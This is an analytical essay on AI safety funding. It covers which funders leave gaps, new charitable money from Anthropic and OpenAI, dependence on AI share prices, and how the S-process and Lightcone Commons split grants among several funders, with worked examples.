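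In 2024, Good Ventures withdrew from several small areas before other funders had taken them on, which suggests that AI safety funders had not planned a division of labour. One was research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. Coefficient Giving announced the withdrawal and invited anyone who wanted to fund such research to get in touch.

In the discussion that followed, Moskovitz explained that every cause he funds takes some of his attention, which he found harder to spare when he lacked conviction. He preferred to let someone who felt strongly about such a cause take charge of it. By October 2025, Good Ventures was open to funding work on digital minds again, and Longview now runs a fund for it.

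Other funders also have clear preferences. Tallinn's priorities, as listed by Manifund, are mostly ways to restrict AI, including speed limits, liability laws and off-switches, though he also wants to support positive uses. Schmidt Sciences mainly funds university research. Macroscopic funds work on AI welfare and on how advanced AI systems might cooperate with one another, neither of which clearly belongs to any of the four routes.

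Reputation explains some of the rest. The same member of Coefficient Giving's policy team says that, besides the policy groups that need funders their audience trusts, some organizations want money from people with no ties to particular AI companies. These are good reasons for one funder to decline to support a group, but they don't ensure that another will fund it.

The legal form of the donor or recipient can also affect which work gets funded. Anthropic has ruled out using the shares in its new charitable fund for lobbying or political giving. Coefficient Giving says it is best placed to fund nonprofits. It will consider companies set up to serve a public benefit, and it offers to refer other promising business proposals to safety-minded investors.

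Funders are also short of people to assess grants. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this work. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on what it can achieve, although it has shortened its investigations and now usually needs only one other person to approve a grant. By Manifund's count, Coefficient Giving has about 70 people for roughly $1 billion a year, or $14 million each, while the OpenAI Foundation has two people for an expected $250 million. With so few staff, the OpenAI Foundation will find it much easier to make large grants to established groups than to look for small ones on a neglected route.

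The closest thing to a coordination plan among these funders is Coefficient Giving's practice of referring projects to other donors. It advises more than 20 of them on AI safety, and its staff regularly refer opportunities that Good Ventures doesn't want. These donors decline most of the recommendations, though the recommended groups often find a funder eventually. A member of its policy team also called Good Ventures one of the most open and flexible of the AI funders it advises, so a project that Good Ventures rejects is likely to face more selective donors.

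Funders seem mostly to follow their own preferences, with limited brokering between them. This can still produce decent coverage, since donors with different preferences will tend to support different routes, but nobody is responsible for checking that every route is covered.

### Gaps between routes and gaps between organizations

A well-funded route can contain organizations that have trouble raising money. If Good Ventures refuses to fund one policy group but funds ten others that do the same job, the route loses little. Most of the known gaps seem at first to affect only individual organizations in this way, though some may affect a whole route.

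#### Conservative policy groups

Good Ventures told its advisers that it was not the right funder for some right-of-centre advocacy on AI. Other donors fund some of this work. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank. On 1 October 2025, Coefficient Giving's chief executive reported that Good Ventures would now consider more right-of-centre policy work, case by case.

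The member of Coefficient Giving's policy team blamed a lack of promising groups, saying that millions of dollars, and perhaps tens of millions, were available for right-of-centre work on catastrophic AI risks, but that years of searching had turned up only a few good opportunities. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, disagreed. He thought that Good Ventures' reluctance had discouraged people from starting such groups, and that Coefficient Giving did not know many of the people who could start them. Either explanation would account for a shortage of applicants, but if Habryka is right, a new donor's public promise to fund conservative groups would lead people to start some.

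This gap could hold back the whole policy route if lasting AI laws need support from both parties. Conservative and progressive groups would then be complements, and more funding for one side could not make up for too little on the other. President Trump's cancellation of President Biden's executive order on AI shows that a safeguard may not last once the other party takes over. The gap does less harm where one party can pass a law and keep it in place without the other's support.

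#### Lightcone

Lightcone, which runs LessWrong and a conference campus in Berkeley, told donors in late 2025 that most large funders could not support it. It said many earlier funders had stopped giving or cut back because of political or institutional constraints, though they still thought its work was cost-effective. Lightcone needed about $2 million for 2026 and expected to close if it raised less than $1.4 million.

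Lightcone described its funders' motives in an appeal for money, so this is not strong evidence of what those funders think. The gap is also narrower than "most large funders" suggests, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund had recommended $1.3 million for Lightcone that year, including a $500,000 matching pledge.

Lightcone is an organization, not a route. Its closure would affect several routes at once, because people who work on each of them use its forum and campus. A funder who considers one route at a time could easily miss a shared service like this, since no single route would justify the full cost.

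#### The claim of two to five times

Coefficient Giving claims that outside donors can find grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal ones. In October 2025 it gave four reasons: Good Ventures leaves some opportunities to others, many groups need a more varied set of funders, new donors can correct Coefficient Giving's blind spots, and the field as a whole is short of money.

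The last of these cannot explain the difference. A general shortage raises the value of Good Ventures' last dollar as well as everybody else's.

Some of the difference may come from grantees' limits on how much one funder may supply, which can mean that an outside dollar unlocks another from Good Ventures. Suppose a dollar spent at such a group does *v* times as much good as Good Ventures' marginal dollar elsewhere. The outside dollar then sends $2 to the group, worth 2*v*, and takes $1 away from Good Ventures' other grants, worth 1. The net gain is

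2*v* − 1

This equals 2 when *v* is 1.5 and 5 when *v* is 3. The group itself would therefore need to be only 1.5 to 3 times as good a use of money, and the match would account for the difference.

If Good Ventures knew that a whole route was short of money and was free to fund it, it would move money there until the advantage disappeared. A lasting advantage must therefore come from something Good Ventures can't do, won't do or hasn't noticed. What it can't do mostly depends on who the donor is, which suggests gaps between organizations. It could have overlooked a whole route, but Coefficient Giving could hardly recommend grants there to other donors if it had overlooked the route too.

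So the claim is good evidence that a new donor can be useful, but weak evidence that any particular route is neglected. The figure is also more than a year old. Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants have nearly tripled since 2025, which should have lowered the value of Good Ventures' marginal dollar. Outside donors' money has also grown and used up some of those donors' best options.

#### Technical safety research

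The best-documented funding gap affecting a whole kind of work is in technical safety research. Coefficient Giving already believed that more capable models were making this research more valuable, but it was slow to act on that view.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some of this work, but it was far too small to fill the gap. It has raised about $30 million in three years, or $10 million a year. Once Coefficient Giving started to catch up, partly through its *Request for Proposals* for technical research, its yearly AI safety commitments rose by $183 million between 2024 and 2025. Not all of that increase went to technical research, but it was nearly 20 times what the smaller fund raises in a year.

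Coefficient Giving had the money to make more technical safety grants but too few grantmakers. Peter Favaloro, who makes those grants, wrote that this had limited the work too much and that people with the technical knowledge were hard to hire. He added that when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start.

Free-riding therefore had little to do with this gap, since no funder was waiting for another to pay. A rich donor without technical staff could not have done much to close it, but a second funder with its own experts could have, because it would have noticed other projects and made different mistakes from Coefficient Giving's.

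Technical research is only one part of the defence against loss of control, and Coefficient Giving was already funding other parts. This route therefore always had some funding, though it was probably weaker than it needed to be while Coefficient Giving was catching up on technical research.

#### Problems that nobody is working on

Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found ambitious AI safety organizations, refers to "critical, basic problems that no one owns". It compares AI with aviation, which has certification authorities and accident investigators, and with finance, which has independent auditors.

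Gaps like these are the closest thing to missing routes, or at least missing parts of routes. They don't show up in grant records because no organization exists to apply. A funder who looks only at applicants' unmet budgets will conclude that everything important is funded.

### New money from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. The listing created three possible sources of charitable money. In the table below, the first two rows use the 23 November closing price of $87.64, and the third uses the $83 listing price.

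| Source | Approximate value | When the money could move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable |
| Employees' pledged shares and the company's match | $70 billion | For many employees, from spring 2027 |
| Seven co-founders' promise to give away 80% of their shares | $112 billion | Up to a year after the listing for some shares |

Canelakes explains how the fund, the donation programme and the founders' promises work. Anthropic owns the fund, which holds 5% of the company's shares, and the board may add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value. About half of the staff take part in the donation programme. Anthropic matches the shares they pledge, three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. The founders' promises are the least certain, since Anthropic describes them in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions"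 of intent.

Even a small part of this money would greatly increase AI safety funding. Manifund's estimates for 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion for the whole field. If the Public Benefit Fund paid out 5% of its value annually, as many foundations do, it would give away $3.7 billion a year. If 2% of the $144 billion in the first two rows went to AI safety in one year, the field would receive $2.9 billion.

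But the announced plans mostly concern other things. Anthropic's examples for the fund are large gifts to traditional nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers whom AI displaces. Anthropic keeps most of its safety research in-house. Separately, it has promised $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places people at nonprofits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. None of these plans directly blocks a route to catastrophe, though help for displaced workers might make it easier for governments to pass good policy.

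The employees' priorities are less clear. The Associated Press reports that nonprofits still have little idea of them, and that charities working on global health and animal welfare are also courting these donors. Many of the employees work on AI, so they may know more than most about technical safety and find it easiest to judge. If so, more money would go to technical safety, which already receives the largest grants. Biosecurity and policy would depend more on advisers such as Longview and Coefficient Giving, or on the minority of employees who know those fields.

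The money may also arrive slowly. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares before spring 2027. They can then put the shares into donor-advised funds, where donors get an immediate tax deduction but face no deadline for passing the money on to charities. Coefficient Giving is spending more now partly to prepare for this. It reasons that organizations need time to hire and plan, so a dollar today is worth more to them than a dollar in two years.

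The OpenAI Foundation has already started giving, and it too funds much besides work on catastrophic risks. Its three programmes cover curing diseases, AI resilience and civil society. Within resilience, it supports biosecurity, cybersecurity and model safety, which correspond fairly well to the routes. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million in grants for scientific data, and the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 local nonprofits that will share $50 million. The Rockefeller Foundation has joined the OpenAI Foundation in a $50 million partnership to improve city services.

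Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, which may strengthen the foundation's interest in loss of control. But groups that criticize OpenAI may not want its foundation's money, or may lose credibility by taking it. The policy route has more of these groups than any other, and they could have the same problem with money from Anthropic and its staff.

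### Fortunes that rise and fall together

As these donors become more important, AI safety funding will depend more on the price of AI shares. Anthropic's stock opened at $111.50 on its first day of trading and closed at $87.64 two trading days later. Over those days, the estimated value of its fund and its employees' pledges fell by $12 billion, nearly seven times what Manifund expects the whole field to receive in 2026.

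The older funders are also exposed to AI companies' share prices. The Associated Press reports that Moskovitz and Tuna, who invested early in Anthropic, moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. Any gain or loss on the stake now falls to the nonprofit instead of to them. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan notes that this would happen only if both Anthropic and OpenAI complete their listings.

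A respectable argument for holding AI shares to pay for AI safety is that the shares should rise as the danger grows if AI advances quickly. If progress is disappointing, there will be less money but also less need for it. A foundation that sold everything and bought government bonds would lose this protection.

The argument fails when share prices and danger move separately. High borrowing costs or a price war between AI companies could sharply lower their valuations while the models kept improving. AI shares also don't always move together. On 23 November, the Nasdaq index rose by about 6% after Nvidia reinstated its chief executive, while Anthropic's shares fell by 1.4%. One day is weak evidence, but it suggests that a donor could keep the link to AI progress without depending on a single company.

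AI safety groups are expanding on Coefficient Giving's larger grants, and many of them hope that Anthropic's staff will help pay for that growth from 2027. If AI shares collapse before the staff can sell, those groups will have higher costs and fewer new donors, and their existing funders may also be poorer.

A crash would hurt some routes more than others. Governments and AI companies would probably keep funding some technical research, and companies would still want to guard their model weights. Biosecurity has fewer alternative private funders, because so much of its money comes through Coefficient Giving and the most obvious replacement is the OpenAI Foundation.

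Even without a crash, a strict law could slow AI companies and lower the value of the shares that fund the campaign to pass it. Donors who have already committed their shares to charity wouldn't lose personally, but they would have less to give away. Some will accept that, as Anthropic apparently did when it paid a group to campaign for safeguards. Donors would find it much harder to accept the losses from a halt to all frontier development, so groups that propose one have the most reason to look for donors whose money comes from elsewhere.

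## Joint funding platforms in use

Most AI safety funders choose their grants separately, but several now allocate part of their money through shared software that collects many people's opinions and calculates which funder should pay for what. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has long used one such system, the *S-process*. In July 2026, Oliver Habryka's organization Lightcone Infrastructure, which had helped build software for the S-process, launched Lightcone Commons, a version open to more funders.

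### How the S-process turns opinions into grants

For each round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recruits evaluators, called recommenders. An evaluator gives each application a *marginal value function*, a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. The curve usually slopes down, because a group spends its first money on what it needs most. An algorithm then lets the evaluators take turns sending the next slice of money wherever their own curves give it the highest value. The fund described this algorithm when it announced the grants from a round with two funders (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

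Suppose two evaluators, Ines and Jon, each direct $300,000 in slices of $100,000. The table shows how highly they value each of the first four slices for three projects.

| Project | Ines | Jon |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | 10, 8, 6, 4 | 4, 2, 1, 0 |
| Policy | 9, 5, 2, 1 | 9, 7, 3, 1 |
| Biological defences | 7, 4, 1, 0 | 6, 5, 2, 1 |

Ines goes first and funds the first slice of weight protection, which she values at 10. Jon funds the first slice of policy, which he values at 9. Ines also valued that slice at 9, but Jon has now paid for it and she values the second at only 5, so she funds the second slice of weight protection. Jon then funds the second slice of policy. Ines's best remaining option is the first slice of biological defences, at 7, and Jon funds the second, at 5. Each project ends up with $200,000.

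If the funders had chosen separately, policy would have received $300,000, weight protection $200,000 and biological defences $100,000. Each would have funded policy without allowing for the other's contribution. Taking turns moved $100,000 from policy to biological defences.

The funder draws the same kind of curve for each evaluator to decide how much money that evaluator directs. The S in "S-process" stands for "simulation", because everyone can see which grants would follow if the funder trusted one evaluator more and another less. Evaluators revise their curves as they argue. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Tallinn could also adjust the final amounts in 2025, when he was the only funder.

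### Funding orders and shared bills

On Lightcone Commons, evaluators state their preferences as a *funding order*, a ranked list of which projects should get the next dollar, and up to what amount. They write it as if they were the only funder in the round. Funders can rank projects the same way, or they can rank evaluators. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, gives the example of a funder who backs one evaluator until that evaluator's recommendations are only as good as the next evaluator's, and then backs both. The lists cover more spending than the budgets allow, so the software can recalculate every grant as soon as a funder joins, leaves or changes their mind.

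When several funders want to pay for the same thing, they share the cost in proportion to their budgets for the round. Suppose Ruth has a budget of $6 million and Omar has $4 million. Ruth wants a certain project to receive $100,000 and Omar wants it to receive $150,000. Ruth pays $60,000 of the first $100,000 and Omar pays $40,000. Omar also pays the remaining $50,000, for a total of $90,000. The same rule applies to the money funders give evaluators to direct. If both funders want an evaluator, Ines, to direct $2 million, Ruth supplies $1.2 million and Omar supplies $0.8 million.

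At the end of a round, each funder sets a budget and an order and sees the resulting grants. If anyone then makes a change, all the others may respond, and the round closes only when every funder has approved their own final grants. Funders can therefore correct a bad division before they pay anything. If the revisions kept repeating without agreement, Habryka would arrange a compromise or remove a funder. Once the round closes, funders have two months to pay, and Habryka bars anyone who doesn't from future rounds.

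Funders pay 5% on top of their grants, with a discount for large sums. Evaluators get 2% and the platform 3%, so on $20 million of grants at the full rate they would receive $400,000 and $600,000. Running such a round takes a lot of work. *Lightspeed Grants*, an earlier programme that used the S-process, paid five evaluators $20,000 each and took roughly eight months of staff time, according to a comment under *I’m interested to know why we haven’t seen Lightspeed Grants again?*

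### What a funder gains by leaving a project out

If Ruth leaves the shared project off her list, Omar pays the full $150,000 he wants it to have. The project loses nothing, but Ruth has $60,000 more for projects that only she likes, and Omar has $60,000 less for his own. If Omar left it out instead, he would save $90,000, but the project would get only $100,000, the most Ruth would give it. If both left it out, it would get nothing, as happened to charity X when Alice and Bob both waited.

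Lightcone Commons admits that its cost-sharing rule is imperfect but calls it "good enough". An evaluator who took part in four S-process rounds thinks people could game the system somewhat, but not without making it obvious, which would defeat the purpose. This is plausible because every funder and evaluator can see evaluators' orders by default, and funders can simulate how they and others would share a bill. If Ruth has praised a project and then drops it from her list, Omar will see his own bill rise and can respond before anyone approves the round.

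But Omar may not be able to tell whether Ruth is gaming the system or has honestly changed her mind, especially if she is new and has never said what she values. The same evaluator credits the Survival and Flourishing Fund with unusual success in keeping people from gaming its process. That record is only partly relevant, because in a round with a single funder, as in 2025, there is no other funder to leave paying.

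The rule is fair only relative to the amount each funder chooses to bring to the round, so Ruth can also lower her share without hiding any of her preferences. If she brings only $1 million and gives her other $5 million elsewhere, she pays 20% of the first $100,000 instead of 60%. This would not normally be considered cheating, since most large funders have other programmes. Moskovitz tentatively pledged about $5 million to the first round and Tallinn pledged $10 million, so Moskovitz would pay $1 for every $2 from Tallinn on projects they both liked. But Coefficient Giving, whose largest funding partner is Moskovitz's foundation, is on track to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety this year.

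A smaller funder can occasionally get a better result, without any waste, by leaving a cause off its list. In the earlier example with four causes, one funder had $9 million for model weights, biological defences and policy, and another had $1 million for policy and control research. If both used funding orders that raised their causes evenly, the smaller funder would pay a tenth of policy's funding and have only about $909,000 left for control research. If it dropped policy from its list, it could give control research the full $1 million, as it would under the equilibrium distribution rule.

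### The first round

The tentative pledges Habryka listed at the launch totaled about $24.3 million. The last column shows what each funder would pay towards a $100,000 grant that all of them wanted.

| Funder | Pledge | Share of a $100,000 grant |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million | $41,200 |
| Dustin Moskovitz | About $5 million | $20,600 |
| Anonymous donor | At least $3 million | $12,300 |
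| Second anonymous donor | At least $2 million | $8,200 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $2 million | $8,200 |
| ARM Fund | About $2 million | $8,200 |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | About $200,000 | $800 |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | About $100,000 | $400 |

Tallinn made his $10 million conditional on another $10 million from other funders, which works like an assurance contract. The others had pledged about $14.3 million, but only about $9.3 million without Moskovitz. If Moskovitz had withdrawn and nobody had replaced his money, Tallinn could have withdrawn too, and the round would have lost more than 60% of its funds.

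The condition treats every project alike, so it gives other donors a reason to join without steering money towards any particular route. It is less clear whether it brought in new money for AI safety. The Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund already spent nearly all their money on AI. Moskovitz said he would give $10 million over the first year if the first round went well, but he could have given that money through Coefficient Giving instead.

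Applications closed on 23 August, and Habryka aimed to announce the grants by 23 October. The funders had settled the grants by mid-November. To judge what the platform added, one would need to know what the same funders would have funded separately, as well as which routes the round supported. Lightcone Commons could find out by asking each funder to submit a list of what it would fund alone, before seeing anyone else's, and comparing those lists with the final grants.

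### Grants that cannot wait

Both systems let trusted people pay for urgent work before a round ends. The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls these early payments *speculation grants*. By the time it announced its 2025 recommendations, grantors had already paid out about $6.7 million. The evaluators' recommendations covered all but about $590,000 (9%) of that. The evaluators recommended $383,000 for the Secure AI Project, for example, which had already received or been promised $520,000. This overlap is only weak evidence that the grantors forecast well, because a speculation grant was also the normal way into the round, so the evaluators were mostly choosing among projects that grantors already liked.

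Lightcone Commons has dropped that entry requirement and calls its version *direct grants*. Suppose a grantor with a $100,000 budget gives a project $10,000. If the next round allocates $40,000 to the project, $10,000 of that goes back into the grantor's budget and the project receives the other $30,000. If the round allocates nothing, the grantor has $90,000 left, though funders may repay part of a grant that nearly succeeded. Grantors can therefore insure a project against getting nothing later.

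The repayments also favour grantors who agree with the evaluators. A grantor who backs an approach the evaluators neglect will lose budget, even if the evaluators are wrong. Funders can correct this by topping up the grantor's budget, but only if they notice that the grantor was right.

Fast grants by individuals recall the FTX Future Fund, which also let chosen people hand out its money. Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, suspected that the "freewheeling" days of 2022 might be returning and asked what Lightcone Commons could do to make things go better. Funders on Lightcone Commons can review each direct grant themselves, leave a simple checklist to staff, or let grants go out unreviewed. Reviewing each grant themselves is safer but loses some of the speed that direct grants are meant to provide.

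### Matching pledges

Since 2025, applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund have been able to request part of their funding as a *matching pledge*, which the funder pays only as other donors give. The applicant chooses a matching rate, a fundraising target, a deadline and an amount to receive first as an ordinary grant. The fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* gives the example of an institute that requests the first $35,000 as an ordinary grant and then $2 for each $1 it raises, up to $50,000 raised. If the evaluators recommend $100,000, the institute gets $35,000 outright and a pledge of $65,000, which it can claim in full by raising $32,500.

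Applicants who ask for a matching pledge get a higher score. The algorithm calculates what each organization would receive without matching. It then divides the value of that money plus the outside donations it is expected to attract by the value of the money alone, and multiplies the organization's marginal value functions by the result.

In the example with Ines and Jon, this can change which routes receive money. Suppose the weight-protection group asks for all its funding as a one-for-one match. Its $200,000 is worth 18 by Ines's values (10 + 8). With another $200,000 from outside donors, it is worth 28, so the algorithm multiplies her values for the group by 28/18, or about 1.56. The value of the group's third slice rises from 6 to about 9.3, which is more than the 7 for the first slice of biological defences. Ines now gives her last $100,000 to weight protection, which gets $300,000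 in total, while biological defences fall to $100,000.

This makes sense if the match brings in the extra donations. But the fund's rules also count gifts that donors had planned or promised before the pledge, and gifts from people who didn't know about it. A group could claim the full amount pledged to it using a grant that another foundation had already promised, without persuading anyone to give more. The rules do exclude donations from the round's funders and from organizations they fund.

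If matching raised outside donations by a fifth, roughly as in Karlan and List's letters, only about $33,000 of the weight-protection group's $200,000 would be new. The multiplier would then be about 1.11, the third slice would be worth less than 7, and Ines would still choose biological defences. The bonus therefore diverts money from biological defences to attract donations that would mostly have arrived anyway.

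Lightcone Commons gives matching pledges no special treatment. Applicants may mention that they want one, and evaluators can weigh this like any other evidence of cost-effectiveness. Habryka wanted to remove the special code, and said in the discussion that he found the idea a bit confusing and didn't expect many requests. A previous applicant for a matching pledge welcomed the change because much of the matching did not change what donors gave. The applicant also said it would be odd for a Coefficient Giving grant to unlock money that Moskovitz gave through Lightcone Commons.

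Matching pledges can still help a group that depends too much on Tallinn become more independent, because the group has more reason to look for other donors if some of his money depends on finding them. The fund could pursue that goal without counting every matched dollar as new money.

### Advisers and pooled funds

Donors can also coordinate through an adviser, as they do when Coefficient Giving refers them to groups that Good Ventures has passed over. Good Ventures isn't funding these groups, so donors don't need a formula for splitting the costs with it. An adviser can also take complementarity into account, for example by telling a donor that a large new grant for technical research has made policy work more urgent.

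The donors have to trust that advice because they usually see less of one another's plans than funders on Lightcone Commons do. Their adviser also works for Good Ventures, so it could steer them towards grants that Good Ventures would otherwise have made.

Most people who give a few hundred dollars will never get individual advice. Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* describes a pooled fund to which 2,171 donors gave $1.5 million in 2025, about $690 each. Longview's staff choose the grants, and say the fund lets them fill strategic gaps and act within days. On Lightcone Commons, by comparison, Habryka suggests that a funder with no trusted evaluator spend about ten hours choosing one, which would be hard to justify for a $690 donation.

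Governments and companies can also pool money. The Alignment Project has £27 million for alignment research, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. UK AISI, the government institute that runs it, received more than 800 applications for the first round. The people running a fund like this can compare projects within one approach to AI safety, but each partner still has to decide how much to give that approach compared with others.

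### Can a ranked list handle complementary routes?

The S-process and Lightcone Commons value each project according only to its own funding. An evaluator can't enter one value for weight protection if biological defences are well funded and another if they are not. A careful funder can still account for a good deal of the complementarity between projects in a ranked list.

In the earlier example, Ruth and Omar had $6 million and $4 million to divide between routes A and B, and their wrong guesses about each other left A with $1 million and B with $9 million. On Lightcone Commons, Ruth could submit an order that raised A's total to $1 million, then B's to $1 million, then A's to $2 million, then B's to $2 million, and so on. If Omar put all his money into B, her order would send $5 million to A and $1 million to B, giving each route $5 million. She would not have to guess his choice, because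 her order responds to the totals.

Such a list can also work under the product rule if it ranks routes by the percentage by which the next grant would raise their chances of success. In the first example of this kind, A had a 0.6 chance, B had a 0.2 chance, and a grant could raise either by 0.1. That is a 17% improvement for A and a 50% improvement for B, so B comes first. If other donors raise B to 0.8, a further 0.1 improves it by only 12.5%, and A moves ahead. Each route's percentage depends only on its own chances, so a separate curve for each route is enough.

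Real lists rank projects, however, and several projects may serve the same route. Suppose Ruth wants $1 million to go to policy work, so she lists two similar policy groups for $500,000 each, followed by control research. If another funder gives $1 million to the first group, policy work already has the full amount she wanted. But unless she notices and changes her list, $500,000 will still go to the second group before control research gets anything.

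The software has the same trouble with projects that can't both go ahead. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* asks organizations not to submit mutually exclusive applications, because funders might each fund a different one and "we won't know what to do". If the software can't handle two plans from one applicant, it is unlikely to detect when two applicants offer substitutes.

A list also can't express a condition such as "fund A only if someone funds B". In the earlier standoff, neither funder would pay for one route unless the other was funded too. Funders in that position could still make the deal during final approvals, with each refusing to approve its grant if the other's was dropped. The last stage of a round could therefore serve as an assurance contract covering both routes, although the funders would have to notice this option themselves.

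Ruth could also partly solve the problem by delegating to one specialist evaluator for each route and increasing their budgets together. Each specialist would avoid funding too many similar projects, while Ruth kept the routes in balance. She would still have to account for the money each route received from other evaluators and outside funders. She would also need the right specialists, and none of the seven evaluators Habryka named at the launch was included as a biosecurity expert.

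A donor who cares about one neglected area can also reserve money for it. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* invites applications to a fund sponsored by the research organization Ought, and those applications also enter the standard round. Someone could sponsor a fund for biological defences in the same way. This would guarantee that area some money, but the sponsor would still have to work out how much the area needed.

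None of these platforms has a formal way to value a set of grants as a whole. Conitzer and Sandholm's bids would allow it in principle, and the calculation would be manageable with a handful of routes. Writing the software would probably be easier than getting evaluators to agree on which projects belong to which route and how strongly the routes depend on one another.

### Too many applications and too little time

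In the 2026 S-process round, evaluators still had more than 200 applications to consider after the first filter. The fund expected each evaluator to spend about 30 hours on the round, or about nine minutes per application, including discussion. One evaluator who usually spends more than 30 hours still felt very short of time and thought the process was clearly breaking down.

Lightcone Commons no longer asks every evaluator to look at every application. Its staff read and rate all applications first, and it expects new evaluators to spend at least 40 to 50 hours getting started and another 20 to 30 each quarter. This division of work should allow closer scrutiny of each project, but if evaluators all keep to their own fields, fewer people will compare approaches from different fields. A reader of the launch post also asked whether the staff's ratings would influence funding before any evaluator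 had seen the applications.

Delay is the other common complaint. Another reader calculated that quarterly rounds with a two-month wait could leave applicants without an answer for up to five months. Habryka replied that only the first round had a fixed closing date, that the average wait would be closer to two months, and that he hoped to move to monthly rounds in early 2027. He eventually wants most successful applicants to get at least part of their money through direct grants within one or two weeks. For comparison, Resolution and Coefficient Giving took six weeks to agree on $160 million.

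### Shared mistakes

When funders decide independently, an applicant wrongly rejected by one can try another. If each of four funders has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all four reject it is under 1%. If all four rely on one evaluator with the same error rate, the chance is 30%. Lightcone Commons makes applications visible to all its funders by default and encourages evaluators to share their opinions, so one damaging assessment can reach all of them.

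Payment may also push evaluators towards agreement. They earn 2% of whatever funders allocate to them, so an evaluator who directed all of Tallinn's $10 million would earn $200,000. An evaluator who wants more work therefore has a reason to recommend what the largest funders already like.

Evaluators for the Survival and Flourishing Fund have so far disagreed a good deal. In 2025, the fund had a main track with six evaluators and two smaller tracks, on fairness and freedom, with three each. The main track accounted for 97% of the $2.25 million recommended for SecureDNA and SecureBio. Evaluators in the other tracks may have recommended little partly because the two organisations already had enough support, but without the main track, biological defences might have received very little.

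The fund also created an artificial evaluator whose values were the average of the other evaluators'. This evaluator directed $3.58 million, about a tenth of the round, including $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR.AI. Averaging favours groups that many evaluators think are good, even if few would rank them first. It helps a neglected approach less if only one evaluator understands it, so a round also needs to let individual evaluators support work they are enthusiastic about.

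Funders on Lightcone Commons can't vote against a project. In the $150,000 example, Omar sets the total because he is the more enthusiastic funder, and Ruth can refuse to contribute but can't lower it. This protects unusual ideas from a cautious majority, but it also lets the most optimistic person with enough money decide the size of a grant. A project can still go ahead when one funder thinks it is useful and nine others think it is dangerous.

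### Who ends up with the influence

Much of the money can depend on a few people's opinions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected the freedom track's three evaluators to direct between $2 million and $4 million in 2025. They directed $14 million, or 41% of the round. Tallinn chose to rely on them that much and could have changed his mind, but the applicants had no say.

Habryka recruits evaluators for Lightcone Commons, is one himself, and can remove a funder who blocks agreement. His organization has received money from Tallinn and runs LessWrong, where many applicants and evaluators discuss their work. Of the six other evaluators he named at the launch, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are leading figures at MIRI, and Caleb Parikh headed both the Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund.

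These overlaps create opportunities for favouritism but do not show that any has occurred. Soares was on the fund's main track in 2025, and that track recommended only $46,000 of MIRI's $1.6 million, with the rest coming from the freedom track. Funders on Lightcone Commons can also bring their own evaluators, read almost all the assessments before committing money, and leave at any time.

Spreading influence among independent sources of money would be harder for a platform. Tallinn and Moskovitz made about 62% of the first round's pledges, and if Chen is right, both their fortunes depend heavily on AI. Recruiting Anthropic employees would bring in new opinions and perhaps new knowledge of neglected technical work, but their money depends on AI too.
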